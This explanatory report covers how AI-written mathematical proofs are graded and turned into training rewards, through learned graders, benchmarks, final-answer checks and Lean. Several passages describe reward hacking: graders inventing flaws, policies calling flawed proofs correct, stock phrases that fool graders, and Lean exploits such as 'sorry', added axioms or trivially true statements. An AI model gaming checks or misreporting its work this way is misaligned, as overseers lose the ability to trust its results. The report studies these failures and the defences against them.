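These labels measure whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. A model may make a false claim and then ignore it, or correct it two lines later. If the second model recovers from a certain false step 20% of the time, at least one of four attempts will succeed 59% of the time, and at least one of eight will succeed 83% of the time, so more attempts make the label worse. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more than four attempts. True steps can also get the wrong label. If a problem is so hard that the second model solves it only 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time.

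Zhang and colleagues compared label sources and found that these automatic labels performed worst overall, but that the results depended on problem difficulty. On school word problems, their reward model trained on automatic labels was better at finding errors than the one trained on human labels. On the hardest problems, it located the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and recognised only 54% of flawless solutions as flawless, compared with 30% and 86% for the model trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where an AI judge and the automatic labels put the first error in the same place. This removed about 60% of the data, and the reward model trained on the rest did about as well as one trained on all of the AI judge's labels.

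### A grader trained on experts' scores

Grading a proof requires reading its argument, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained an AI grader to do this. The team collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model write the proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

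The grader reads a problem and a proof, without an official solution, then lists any flaws and gives a score. If its score is s′ and the expert's was s, the first version of its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

so a perfect match earned 1 and a miss by half a point earned 0.5. This checks the score but not the reasons for it. A grader could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving it 0 and inventing a flaw, while the real one went unnoticed. The mathematicians therefore also scored the grader's critiques, and the team trained a second model to judge whether the claimed flaws existed and justified the score. The grader's reward became

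(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where m is the second model's score for the critique, again 0, 0.5 or 1. (Both versions also required the right format.) The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model itself measured this rise, after the team had trained the grader to do well by its standards.

The team then used the grader as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. When DeepSeek's model had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. So the team made honesty about flaws part of the reward:

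0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment)

where the self-assessment's score combines the same two tests that the grader faced. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the policy accurately describes what is wrong with it and nothing if the policy insists that it is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and the experts took longer to find them. DeepSeek first gave the experts several AI critiques of each proof, and then replaced the experts with this procedure:

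1. The grader writes many independent critiques of a proof.
2. The second model checks each critique that reports a flaw several times, and the majority decides whether the critique is valid.
3. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported flaw turns out to be real, the proof gets a 1.
5. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

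This procedure supplied every label in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" but give no number.

Running the grader repeatedly works well for catching flaws that it sometimes detects. If each critique has a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, 64 independent critiques will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. Repetition doesn't help when the grader never detects the flaw. A proof with such a flaw gets a score of 1 and enters the training data as an example of a rigorous proof, so the next grader is trained to pass similar proofs.

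The best evidence that automatic labeling didn't go badly wrong comes from mathematicians who checked the final model's proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. This took a lot of computing, since the search on a hard problem began with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 in all. The mathematicians read only the highest-scoring proofs for 24 contest problems, so their verdicts show that the model could pick out its best work, but not how many of the automatic training labels were right.

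### 20,904 examples in under 100 hours

Yang and colleagues also automated most of their training labels, but used people to decide which batches of labels to trust. Four AI models wrote proofs of contest problems from scratch, by rephrasing official solutions, or by filling in steps that the team had removed from them. Proofs with the same problem source, method and model formed a batch, which the team called a slice.

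Every proof then got five AI verdicts, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one each from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the team kept only proofs on which all five agreed. Next, people checked a sample from each slice in three rounds, covering about 2.5% of the slice and at least 30 proofs. The team threw out the whole slice if people agreed with the AI verdicts on less than 75% of proofs in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third.

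Only 18 of 30 slices passed. In the other 12, people disagreed too often with unanimous verdicts from five AI judgements, so developers have reason to check such verdicts before relying on them. In the accepted slices, people and AI agreed on 94.3% of proofs on average. The true rate is probably a little lower, because slices whose samples happened to show high agreement were more likely to pass.

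The finished training set had 20,904 examples. Yang and colleagues say that the checks took under 100 hours and that labelling everything by hand would have taken at least 1,200. The 1,200-hour estimate is rough. At the assumed rate of 50 hours per thousand proofs, the full set would take 1,045 hours, and only 15,076 of the examples needed AI verdicts. Most of the others were official solutions, versions of student work that coaches had already scored, or deliberately useless answers. Labelling the 15,076 by hand would take about 750 hours with one reader per proof and 1,500 with two, which is at least seven or fifteen times as long as the checks took.

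The resulting graders were good for their size. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, correctly judged 82.4% of 238 proofs that people had double-checked, up from 72.5% before this training. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had supplied some of the labels, were each right about 75% of the time. A grader can therefore become more accurate than models that helped label its training data, presumably because the unanimity rule and the human checks removed many of their mistakes. But the smallest grader, with 8 billion parameters, caught only about 57% of the flawed proofs.

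Yang and colleagues also tested a grader that Dekoninck and colleagues had built by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 human labels from the Open Proof Corpus.

| Grader | Right on the Open Proof Corpus | Right on Yang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| After about 3,000 human labels | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| After 20,904 mostly AI-made labels | 75.7% | 76.8% |

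Human labels worked better on proofs like the ones people had labelled, but made the grader worse on the other test. Different grading standards may explain part of this. In the Open Proof Corpus, proofs with small errors pass, so a grader trained on it will seem too lenient to anyone who applies a stricter rule.

### Accepting flawed proofs

In the same paper, OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of early 2025, agreed with the Open Proof Corpus's human judges on 83.1% of proofs, while two human judges agreed with each other on 90.4%. If each human judge is wrong 5% of the time and all mistakes are independent, o3 was wrong on about 13% of proofs, between two and three times as often as the human judges, who were former olympiad contestants.

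More advanced mathematics is harder to grade. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 888 AI-written proofs for problems from university courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with doctoral-level training had read each proof to the end, even after finding a mistake.

The score is designed to expose graders that accept nearly everything. If a grader accepts a share a of the sound proofs and rejects a share b of the flawed ones, its score is

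2ab / (a + b)

A grader that accepts every proof gets a = 100% and b = 0, so it scores 0, while an ordinary average would give it 50%. In the stricter version of the score, rejecting a flawed proof counts only if the grader's explanation matches what the experts found. The table shows five of the 11 models.

| Grader | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons | Strict score |
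|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 47.9 |

Most of these models recognised sound proofs but often failed to reject flawed ones. If ten of 100 proofs were sound, Claude Opus 4.8 would pass nearly all ten, along with about 56 of the 90 flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 would pass eight sound proofs and 24 flawed ones. The imaginary labeller in the earlier example, who missed a tenth of all flaws, passed only nine flawed proofs.

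These rates are for difficult cases, though. Kong and colleagues had a smaller AI model judge each proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts differed. The same graders should do better on a random sample of a policy's output, which would include many obvious failures.

GPT-5.5 passed 112 flawed proofs, almost 90% of which contained either faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. Only one had an unsupported assumption or a misapplied theorem as its main problem. GPT-5.5 may be good at catching errors of that kind, or the benchmark may have contained few of them. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about details that mathematicians conventionally leave out. Mathematicians also disagree with each other about which details a proof can omit.

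Newer models will probably reject more flawed proofs. Kong and colleagues compared how well each model wrote and graded proofs on 31 of the exam problems. Models that wrote better proofs rejected considerably more of the flawed proofs (a correlation of 0.78), but their overall grading scores were hardly better (0.21) because some of them also rejected many sound proofs.

In October 2026, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* tested 20 models on scoring 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7, after people had planted errors in the solutions. It measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two human experts scored 0.76 with each other, and no model agreed with the experts that closely. The human standard was itself fairly loose, since the two experts gave exactly the same score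 only 58% of the time.

A little evidence comes from research-level work. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a collection of theorems from theoretical computer science, uses an AI grader to decide which proofs count as correct. One of the benchmark's authors checked ten proofs by GPT-5.5 that a grader had accepted, and all ten were right. With a sample that small, as many as a quarter of all accepted proofs could be flawed.

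### Eight passes that must all agree

Having a grader check a proof several times and taking the majority verdict helps little. If the grader notices a subtle flaw in only 30% of its attempts, most attempts will miss it, and the majority verdict will be that the proof is correct. But at least one of eight attempts will notice the flaw 94% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore reject a proof if any attempt finds a flaw. On olympiad proofs, this rule kept improving with more attempts, while the performance of majority voting barely changed.

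False alarms also add up over repeated readings. A grader that wrongly reports a fatal flaw in 5% of its readings of a sound proof would reject 34% of sound proofs after eight readings. The rule therefore suits graders that seldom make this mistake, which include strong models.

Kong and colleagues used eight passes in the grader that they built for their own benchmark. They trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 proofs that AI models had repaired by following the experts' corrections. Like DeepSeek, they rewarded the grader for its explanations as well as its verdicts, and this raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 67% to 72%. On 94 proofs that they had kept out of training, requiring all eight passes to accept had this effect:

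| | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score for verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight passes | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs. Eight passes improved the grading, but far less than they would have if the passes made independent mistakes, because the grader mostly gives the same verdict each time, whether it is right or wrong. One pass missed 23% of the flawed proofs, so eight independent passes would all miss the same flaw less than once in 100,000 cases. The actual passes all missed it 15% of the time. Eight independent passes would also have accepted only 19% of the sound proofs, instead of 79%.

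Checking different parts of a proof works better than rereading the whole. Huang and colleagues had a model check the entire proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping at the first flaw, for at most seven checks. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 92% to 85%.

Even this kind of automation needs a fair amount of expert work at the start. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts needed 46 minutes per proof. At that rate, 2,000 annotations would take about 1,500 hours and cost about $150,000 at $100 an hour. But the developer pays for the annotations only once, and can then grade any number of proofs in the same field.

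### A sixth of a cent per proof

A cheap model is good enough as a grader if it also gets an official solution. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave several models an olympiad problem, a correct solution and an AI-written attempt, and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human experts.

| Grader | Agreement with experts on 200 proofs | Cost per proof |
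|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.5% | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.0035 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default effort | 84.0% | $0.035 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | nothing |

The differences between the four models are within the margin of error, and gpt-oss-120b averaged 85.1% over Grayzel's four runs. At these prices, grading the 100,000 proofs for 50,000 comparisons would cost $160 with the cheapest model and about $16,000 with the most expensive. If people graded them at six minutes per proof, as Yang and colleagues' undergraduates did, the work would take about 10,000 hours and cost $200,000 at $20 an hour. At the pace of Hard2Verify's annotators, it would take 250,000 hours and cost $25 million at $100 an hour.

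gpt-oss-120b did badly on Kong and colleagues' benchmark, where it had no official solution to compare with and the proofs were harder. According to Grayzel, a separate study by Naik and colleagues found that cheap models are about 10% less accurate than the leading ones when they work without a solution. A correct solution tells the grader what the key step is, just as it does for a person, so the cheap option covers old contest problems much better than new theorems.

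Grayzel also combined the grades of three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark. When all three had to pass a proof, experts had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. When a majority was enough, experts had failed about one in four. The unanimous rule accepted 78% of the sound proofs, compared with 91% under majority vote. Experts had passed about a third of the proofs in this set. If only a tenth had been sound, around 44% of the proofs passed unanimously would have been flawed, even with the same graders and rule.

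### From easy problems to hard ones

All of these graders learned from proofs that people could still judge. The case for buying a few expensive labels depended on a model applying what it learns from them to harder work, and experiments can test whether it does.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the MATH dataset, which sorts contest problems into five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on solutions to levels 1 to 3, then used them to judge solutions to levels 4 and 5. On these harder problems, weighting a model's answers by the reward models' scores picked the right answer more often than taking the most common one. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against such a reward model. It outperformed policies trained on human solutions or correct answers at all five levels, although its own human supervision covered only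 levels 1 to 3.

The result is striking, but the jump from level 3 to level 5 is modest. Both levels consist of school contest problems with short answers, and their solutions use much the same kinds of steps. The experiment also assumed that accurate labels were available for the easy problems.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that graders get worse at finding errors as problems become harder than those they were trained on. Their reward model trained on human labels, which covered only MATH problems, located the first error in 48% of flawed MATH solutions, 36% of flawed olympiad solutions and 30% of flawed solutions in the hardest set. Over the same range, the share of flawless solutions that it recognised fell only from 90% to 86%. A grader like this therefore misses errors most often on the hardest problems, where people are least able to catch them.

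### Training against a grader

A grader that does well on a fixed test may still be a poor reward, because a policy in training will find answers that fool the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which answers containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase produced false-pass rates of 81% for Llama-3-70B, 67% for Qwen2.5-72B and 15% for GPT-4o. Their review also describes the opposite failure, in a reward model that passed only 2% of the wrong answers in a test but rejected 39% of the right ones.

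One defence is to keep correcting the grader as the policy changes. Ye and Benton (2026) tried this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, on tasks with no right answer. They trained one model to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan experiments for AI safety research proposals. A weak grader gave the rewards, and an expert regularly judged fresh samples so that the team could retrain the grader.

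When the grader was never updated, the policies began to over-optimise against it within a few hundred training steps. They achieved only 8% (stories) and 39% (research plans) of the improvement they made when the expert scored everything. With regular retraining of the grader, they achieved all of it, using a third as many expert judgements for stories and a tenth as many for research plans. Training the grader on the expert's full written comments helped a lot. The policies over-optimised much sooner against a version trained only on the expert's numerical scores.

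The expert was a stronger Claude model, however, so fatigue didn't affect its judgements and they stayed roughly consistent. The human researchers in *TASTE* hardly agreed with each other about similar proposals. Even a tenth of the expert judgements would also be a lot of work for people. Scoring everything took on the order of 100,000 judgements, so a tenth would be about 10,000, or roughly 1,700 hours at the ten minutes per proposal that the *TASTE* researchers spent.

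### Mistakes that graders learn from people

The most serious objection to these experiments is that they train and test the graders on the same kinds of labels, which come from people or from AI with human spot checks. Suppose every labeller passes proofs that misuse the extreme value theorem. The grader learns to pass them too, and the test counts those passes as correct because the same kind of labeller marked it. A grader that rejected them would score lower. High agreement with people therefore can't show that a grader correctly judges work that people misjudge.

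Random labelling mistakes do much less harm. They largely cancel out in training, which is one reason Yang and colleagues' grader could outperform the models that labelled its training data. In a test, they limit the highest score a grader can get. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect grader will match only 95% of them.

Strong graders seem to have reached that ceiling on some tests. Huang and colleagues revisited olympiad proofs that human experts had given full marks but AI graders had rejected, and read the AI graders' descriptions of the supposed flaws.

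| Grader | Cases reviewed | Critical error that the experts had missed | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The samples are tiny, and the reviewers knew the grader's assessments. Still, eight out of ten is a large share, and it means a stronger grader can detect flaws that human examiners missed. It also means the benchmark was penalizing Gemini 3 Pro for correct assessments. Training a grader on those labels would teach it to ignore real errors.

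The review covered only disagreements, so it couldn't reveal flaws that the experts and the grader both missed. Planting errors in proofs is one way to look for such flaws. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* also used an AI model to damage official solutions until they deserved a chosen score. When experts graded 50 of these proofs, their scores were within one point of the intended score 83% of the time. The person or model that plants an error also supplies its label, so the label doesn't depend on a reader noticing the error. But a policy trained against a grader for weeks will make errors that nobody would think to plant.

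The remaining option is to have specialists slowly read a random sample of the proofs the grader passed. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passes are flawed, they would have to read about 300 and find nothing wrong. At Hard2Verify's two and a half hours per proof, that is 750 hours, or $75,000 at $100 an hour, far less than $25 million. The developer would have to repeat the check whenever the policy had changed enough to make new kinds of mistakes, and the sample would still reveal only the flaws that specialists can find.

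## Rewards computed from final answers and formal proofs

Developers can train a model on mathematics without having anyone judge its outputs. A program can compare the model's answer with a known numerical answer, or check every step of a proof written in a formal language. People still have to supply the answer key or the formal statement of the theorem, and neither program checks everything a mathematician would.

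### Matching the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek used a final-answer reward to train an early version of the model, called R1-Zero:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem and puts each answer in a set place, such as a box.
2. A program gives one reward if the answer matches the known one and another, with equal weight, if the output has the right format.
3. The program compares each solution's reward r with those of the other solutions to the same problem, using A = (r − average) / standard deviation.
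4. Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Suppose every solution has the right format but only one of the 16 has the right answer. That solution gets an advantage A of about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions in each, or about 5.3 million in total. At six minutes per solution, the pace of Yang and colleagues' undergraduates, grading them by hand would take one person over 260 years of full-time work. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using fixed rules also meant DeepSeek didn't need the extra computing to keep retraining a learned reward model. A confident tone can't raise a final-answer reward, since the program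 checks only the answer. By November 2025, Shao and colleagues, also at DeepSeek, were calling final-answer rewards the conventional approach, and wrote that they were enough for leading models to score nearly full marks on contests such as AIME.

A program that checks final answers may reject a correct one because it is written differently, such as "0.5" when the program expects "1/2". According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modern systems therefore often simplify expressions algebraically as well as looking for an exact match.

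### Right answers without valid proofs

A more serious weakness is that models can reach right answers by bad reasoning, as Uesato and colleagues found in school word problems. Suppose a problem asks how many regions a circle is divided into when five points on it are joined by straight lines, if no three lines cross at the same point inside it. With one, two, three and four points there are 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. A model that assumes the number keeps doubling will answer 16, the correct answer, and earn the full reward. But with six points there are 31 regions, not 32. The reward has made the model more likely to guess from a pattern, which is one of the faults that failed a proof in the Open Proof Corpus.

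In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues measured how common this was by having their judges read the arguments behind correct answers to recent contest problems. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy on final answers alone, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. It includes a test in which a second model gets the question and the first model's reasoning and must predict the answer. This is an easy way to look for reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion, although it could miss a gap that the second model fills in.

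Problems that ask for a proof have no final answer to check, and training on problems that have one is a poor substitute. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs.

### What Lean checks

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier ones, "A" and "A implies B". Mathematicians don't write papers this way, as Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out, because the lists would be enormous. Software called a proof assistant makes such exhaustive checking practical, and the one most popular with mathematicians is Lean. Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

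```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := Even.add ha hb
```

The part before `:=` is the statement. It takes two natural numbers a and b, evidence `ha` that a is even, and evidence `hb` that b is even. The part after `:=` is the proof, which applies a library theorem to the two pieces of evidence. If someone wrote `Even.add ha ha` by mistake, Lean would reject the proof because it shows that a + a is even, while the statement is about a + b.

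The library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Its version of the extreme value theorem requires a proof that the set is compact, which for an interval means closed and bounded. The interval (0, 1) is not closed, so no such proof exists, and Lean would reject line six of the earlier proof about f.

Lean also rejects true claims that lack a proper justification. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) shows a proof in progress that the square root of 2 is irrational. Lean marked as an error the line stating that a fraction in lowest terms has a numerator and denominator with no common factor, though no mathematician would object to it. As a grader, Lean therefore errs mostly by rejecting sound proofs, while human labellers tend to pass flawed ones.

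### Turning the verdict into a reward

The simplest reward is 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 if it doesn't. A model can also build a proof one instruction at a time, for example by telling Lean to split the problem into cases. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes training that treats each instruction as a move in a game, and a system that also learns from Lean's error messages. Since Lean checks each step, it can provide process supervision without labellers. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes this approach.

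A model could still earn the reward without proving the theorem. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and a file that uses it still compiles, though with a warning. A model could also add the theorem as an axiom, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) guarded against this by copying only the model's proof files into a fresh workspace, where a program confirmed that the statement and definitions were unchanged and that the proof used only permitted axioms. A second, independently written checker then repeated the verification. This was a sensible precaution because Lean itself had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through.

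Fast checking helps a model find proofs as well as learn from them. Arnal and colleagues gave 72 theorems to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to prove in Lean. It proved 43 or 44 of them when it could run Lean and revise its work, but only four when it could just search and edit files. Aleph prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, ran Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem on a set of university contest problems. An undergraduate who spent six minutes on each check would need about 250 hours for one problem.

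### From 19% to 100% on PutnamBench

Models used to be much worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two on PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems that people had translated into Lean. The best openly available formal prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved under 19% of the benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the subset that the judges graded. Seed-Prover, a private system, had reached 50% in Lean, but it used a more elaborate search than Gemini did, so Dekoninck and colleagues warned against comparing its score directly with Gemini's.

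That gap closed within about a year.

| Date | Best result in Lean on PutnamBench |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025, openly available models | under 19% |
| Before Aleph's December 2025 result | 462 of 660 (70%) |
| 22 December 2025 | 637 of 672 (95%) |
| 6 January 2026 | 668 of 672 (99.4%) |
| 25 August 2026 | 672 of 672 (100%) |

The last three results are Aleph's, and *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several other systems with perfect scores by September. Many of these problems have published solutions that models may have seen in training. But Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes a prover that received the December 2025 Putnam problems during the exam and proved all 12 in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. The following month, Liu announced the same score using general-purpose models with no special training in Lean (*Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*,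 2026).

Aleph's proofs cost $74 each on average, including failed attempts, and the most expensive cost $1,469. The average covers both writing and checking a proof, and is less than a third of the $250 it would cost to have Hard2Verify's annotators check one.

More advanced mathematics remains harder. Arnal and colleagues took 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, mostly university course materials, and gave nine models up to $200 per theorem. GPT-6 Astra proved 281 of them and Claude Opus 5 proved 211, while no model proved 59 of them. Every theorem came with the text of an ordinary proof from its source, so GPT-6 Astra failed on 60 theorems that already had a written proof. In a separate test, removing that text made almost no difference, as Opus 5 proved 204 theorems with it and 200 without it. The harder job was building the definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked, which made up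 94% of the code that GPT-6 Astra's proofs relied on.

### Checking the statement instead of the proof

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The same statement written in Lean for all natural numbers is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

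People would probably notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous in training. Suppose a theorem about functions accidentally requires f(0) to be both positive and negative. No function meets that condition, so the theorem is trivially true, and a model can earn the full reward with a one-line proof.

PutnamBench had a weakness of this kind. For problems that ask whether a claim is true, the Lean version left a blank for the answer and asked for a proof that the claim holds exactly when the answer does. Topaz, Renshaw and Rute (2024) noted in a forum discussion that a solver could fill the blank with the claim itself, which makes the proof trivial. The benchmark had been public for two years when Logical Intelligence's prover, Aleph, found 28 formal statements, about 4% of the total, that didn't match the English problems. The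 company's staff checked each correction by hand. Aleph found the errors while trying to prove the statements, which seems more likely to expose statements that are impossible to prove than ones that are too easy.

Formalizing research-level statements takes more expertise. In *FORMALTCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science into Lean. The five annotators had doctoral-level backgrounds and had each published several papers at the field's top conferences. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the first drafts, and the annotators checked and corrected them. They substantially revised 31% of the formal statements but only 15% of the formal proofs, probably because Lean had already caught most of the mistakes in the proofs.

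The team also tested models on each task separately. With eight attempts per theorem, the best model, Claude Opus 5, proved 28.7% of the statements the annotators had prepared. When it translated the theorems itself, only 11.2% of its statements counted as correct. The second figure probably understates the model's ability, because a translation counted only if an automatic search could prove it equivalent to the annotators' version, and the search may fail even when the two are equivalent. GPT-6 Astra, which did best on Arnal and colleagues' theorems, wasn't in the test.

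Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. The proofs in FormalTCS average 1,888 lines, while a typical statement that GPT-6 Astra proved in AutoformBench depended on only 22 lines of new definitions. The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, is one extreme exception. According to Xena, a Lean statement of it relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

The developer also has to check each statement only once. Suppose an expert spends three hours checking a statement at $100 an hour, and the policy then makes 128 attempts to prove it. The check costs $300, or $2.34 per attempt. Having people grade all 128 attempts at Hard2Verify's pace would cost $32,000.

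### Proofs written in ordinary language

If developers want a model to write proofs that people can read but a proof assistant can grade, a second model would have to translate each proof into formal language. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) tested this on correct solutions to school word problems, translating one sentence at a time for Isabelle, another proof assistant. Each failed step could be retried up to ten times. In about half of the solutions, no step passed. Only 27.9% passed completely, so a reward that required a complete pass would have rejected nearly three out of four correct solutions.

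Hu and colleagues blame the sentences more than the translating model, though the model had only 8 billion parameters and a current one would surely do much better. One solution contained "Make sure you see why this is the case", which makes no claim that a program could check. Another sentence used a fact that the solution justified only in the next sentence, so the two had to swap places before the program could check them in order. When the researchers lightly edited 100 number theory solutions to remove such problems, the share that passed completely rose from 6% to 12%.

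A translator can also make a bad proof pass. If a proof wrongly uses the extreme value theorem to show that f is bounded, a capable model translating it may find a different, valid reason and write that in Lean instead. Lean will accept the formal proof, and the written one will get a reward it doesn't deserve. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes several mismatches between written proofs and their Lean versions, including in OpenAI's 2026 result on the equations of fluid flow. A mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem that Lean checked, but it makes Lean's verdict an unreliable label for the written proof.

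### What neither reward covers

Final-answer rewards didn't depend on how clearly R1-Zero wrote, and its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and accepted slightly lower accuracy. A program can count those words, but whether an explanation is clear still depends on the reader. A proof that Lean accepts can also be hard to follow or badly organised. Arnal and colleagues note that acceptance doesn't show that the code is good enough to add to a shared library.

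For helpfulness, DeepSeek went back to comparisons. It trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies, with another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, judging each pair four times in random order. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. Summaries of novels are similarly difficult to check, because no one can state in Lean that a summary covers what matters in the book.

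A proof checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. Wang and colleagues had AI agents propose new results in theoretical computer science, and an AI judge filtered out proposals that seemed unoriginal. Two experts then reviewed each of the remaining 64 for novelty and value. Only six passed both the experts' review and the proof check, and most of the others were rejected because they offered little that was new.

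## How laboratories and mathematicians handle more proofs than people can check

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-written proofs of open research problems faster than mathematicians could read them. How people coped is useful evidence, because nobody had an answer key and the experts had other work to do. It is weaker evidence about training, because the public sees only the results that companies chose to release. OpenAI disclosed how much computing its results took and how many problems it had tried, but those details don't show which labels or rewards were used to train the model.

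### 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted results from an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

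The release took about 2,200 hours of model time, at three hours per manuscript. A specialist who needed a week to check each manuscript would take more than 14 years to check them all.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) report in *The Industrialization of Noise* that 162 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had a Lean proof, which left 560 for people to read or take on trust. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI's notes warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. The company soon withdrew or revised several manuscripts, but others may also be flawed, since it could only correct errors that somebody had found.

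The 4,000 attempts are a reason for caution. If each group of papers answers one problem, more than 3,600 attempts produced nothing that OpenAI released. If all of those had ended in plausible but wrong proofs, a reader who missed the flaw in one proof out of ten would have accepted about 360, nearly as many as there are groups in the release. The model presumably gave up on many problems without inventing a proof, so the actual number would be much smaller.

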